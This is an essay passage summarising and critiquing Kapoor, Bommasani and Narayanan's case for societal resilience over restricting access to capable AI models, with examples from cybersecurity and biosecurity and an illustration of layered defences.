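Some researchers think that governments should worry less about who has a model and more about what an attacker could achieve with it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad set of defences and write that resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is "the most neglected component today" and "must become central".

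Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument at greater length in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that keeping a capability out of people's hands depends on a single chokepoint and can gain a few months at most. Governments that insisted on it anyway would need ever more intrusive powers over research and publication. Better defences work whichever model an attacker uses. For cybersecurity, they propose AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. For biology, they propose tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps, alongside the screening of DNA orders.

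Their main historical example is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. It has long been far better than unaided humans at parts of the job and is free to everyone, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders, who had better access to the systems they were testing. They admit that earlier transitions were painful and that teenagers could once bring down major shopping sites.

Several weak barriers can stop as many attacks as one strong barrier, and they leave some protection if one of them fails. If an attacker has to get past three barriers and each stops half of the attempts that reach it, one attempt in eight gets through, the same as with a single barrier that stops 87.5%. If one of the three fails completely, a quarter of attempts get through, but if the single barrier fails, they all do. This comparison assumes that the barriers fail independently, and a very capable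 model might help an attacker past several at once.

Resilience would also avoid the problem of substitution, since a hospital with up-to-date software is safer whichever model an attacker uses. But it requires thousands of organisations to spend money and do competent work. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record of coordinating such efforts, and suspect this is why restrictions on a few companies look attractive.

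They are probably right that resilience deserves more money than it gets, but by their own reasoning, delay also has some value, because they accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. That time would be too short to prepare a vaccine, though, so governments would have to build biological defences before an open model could substantially help someone make a pandemic virus.
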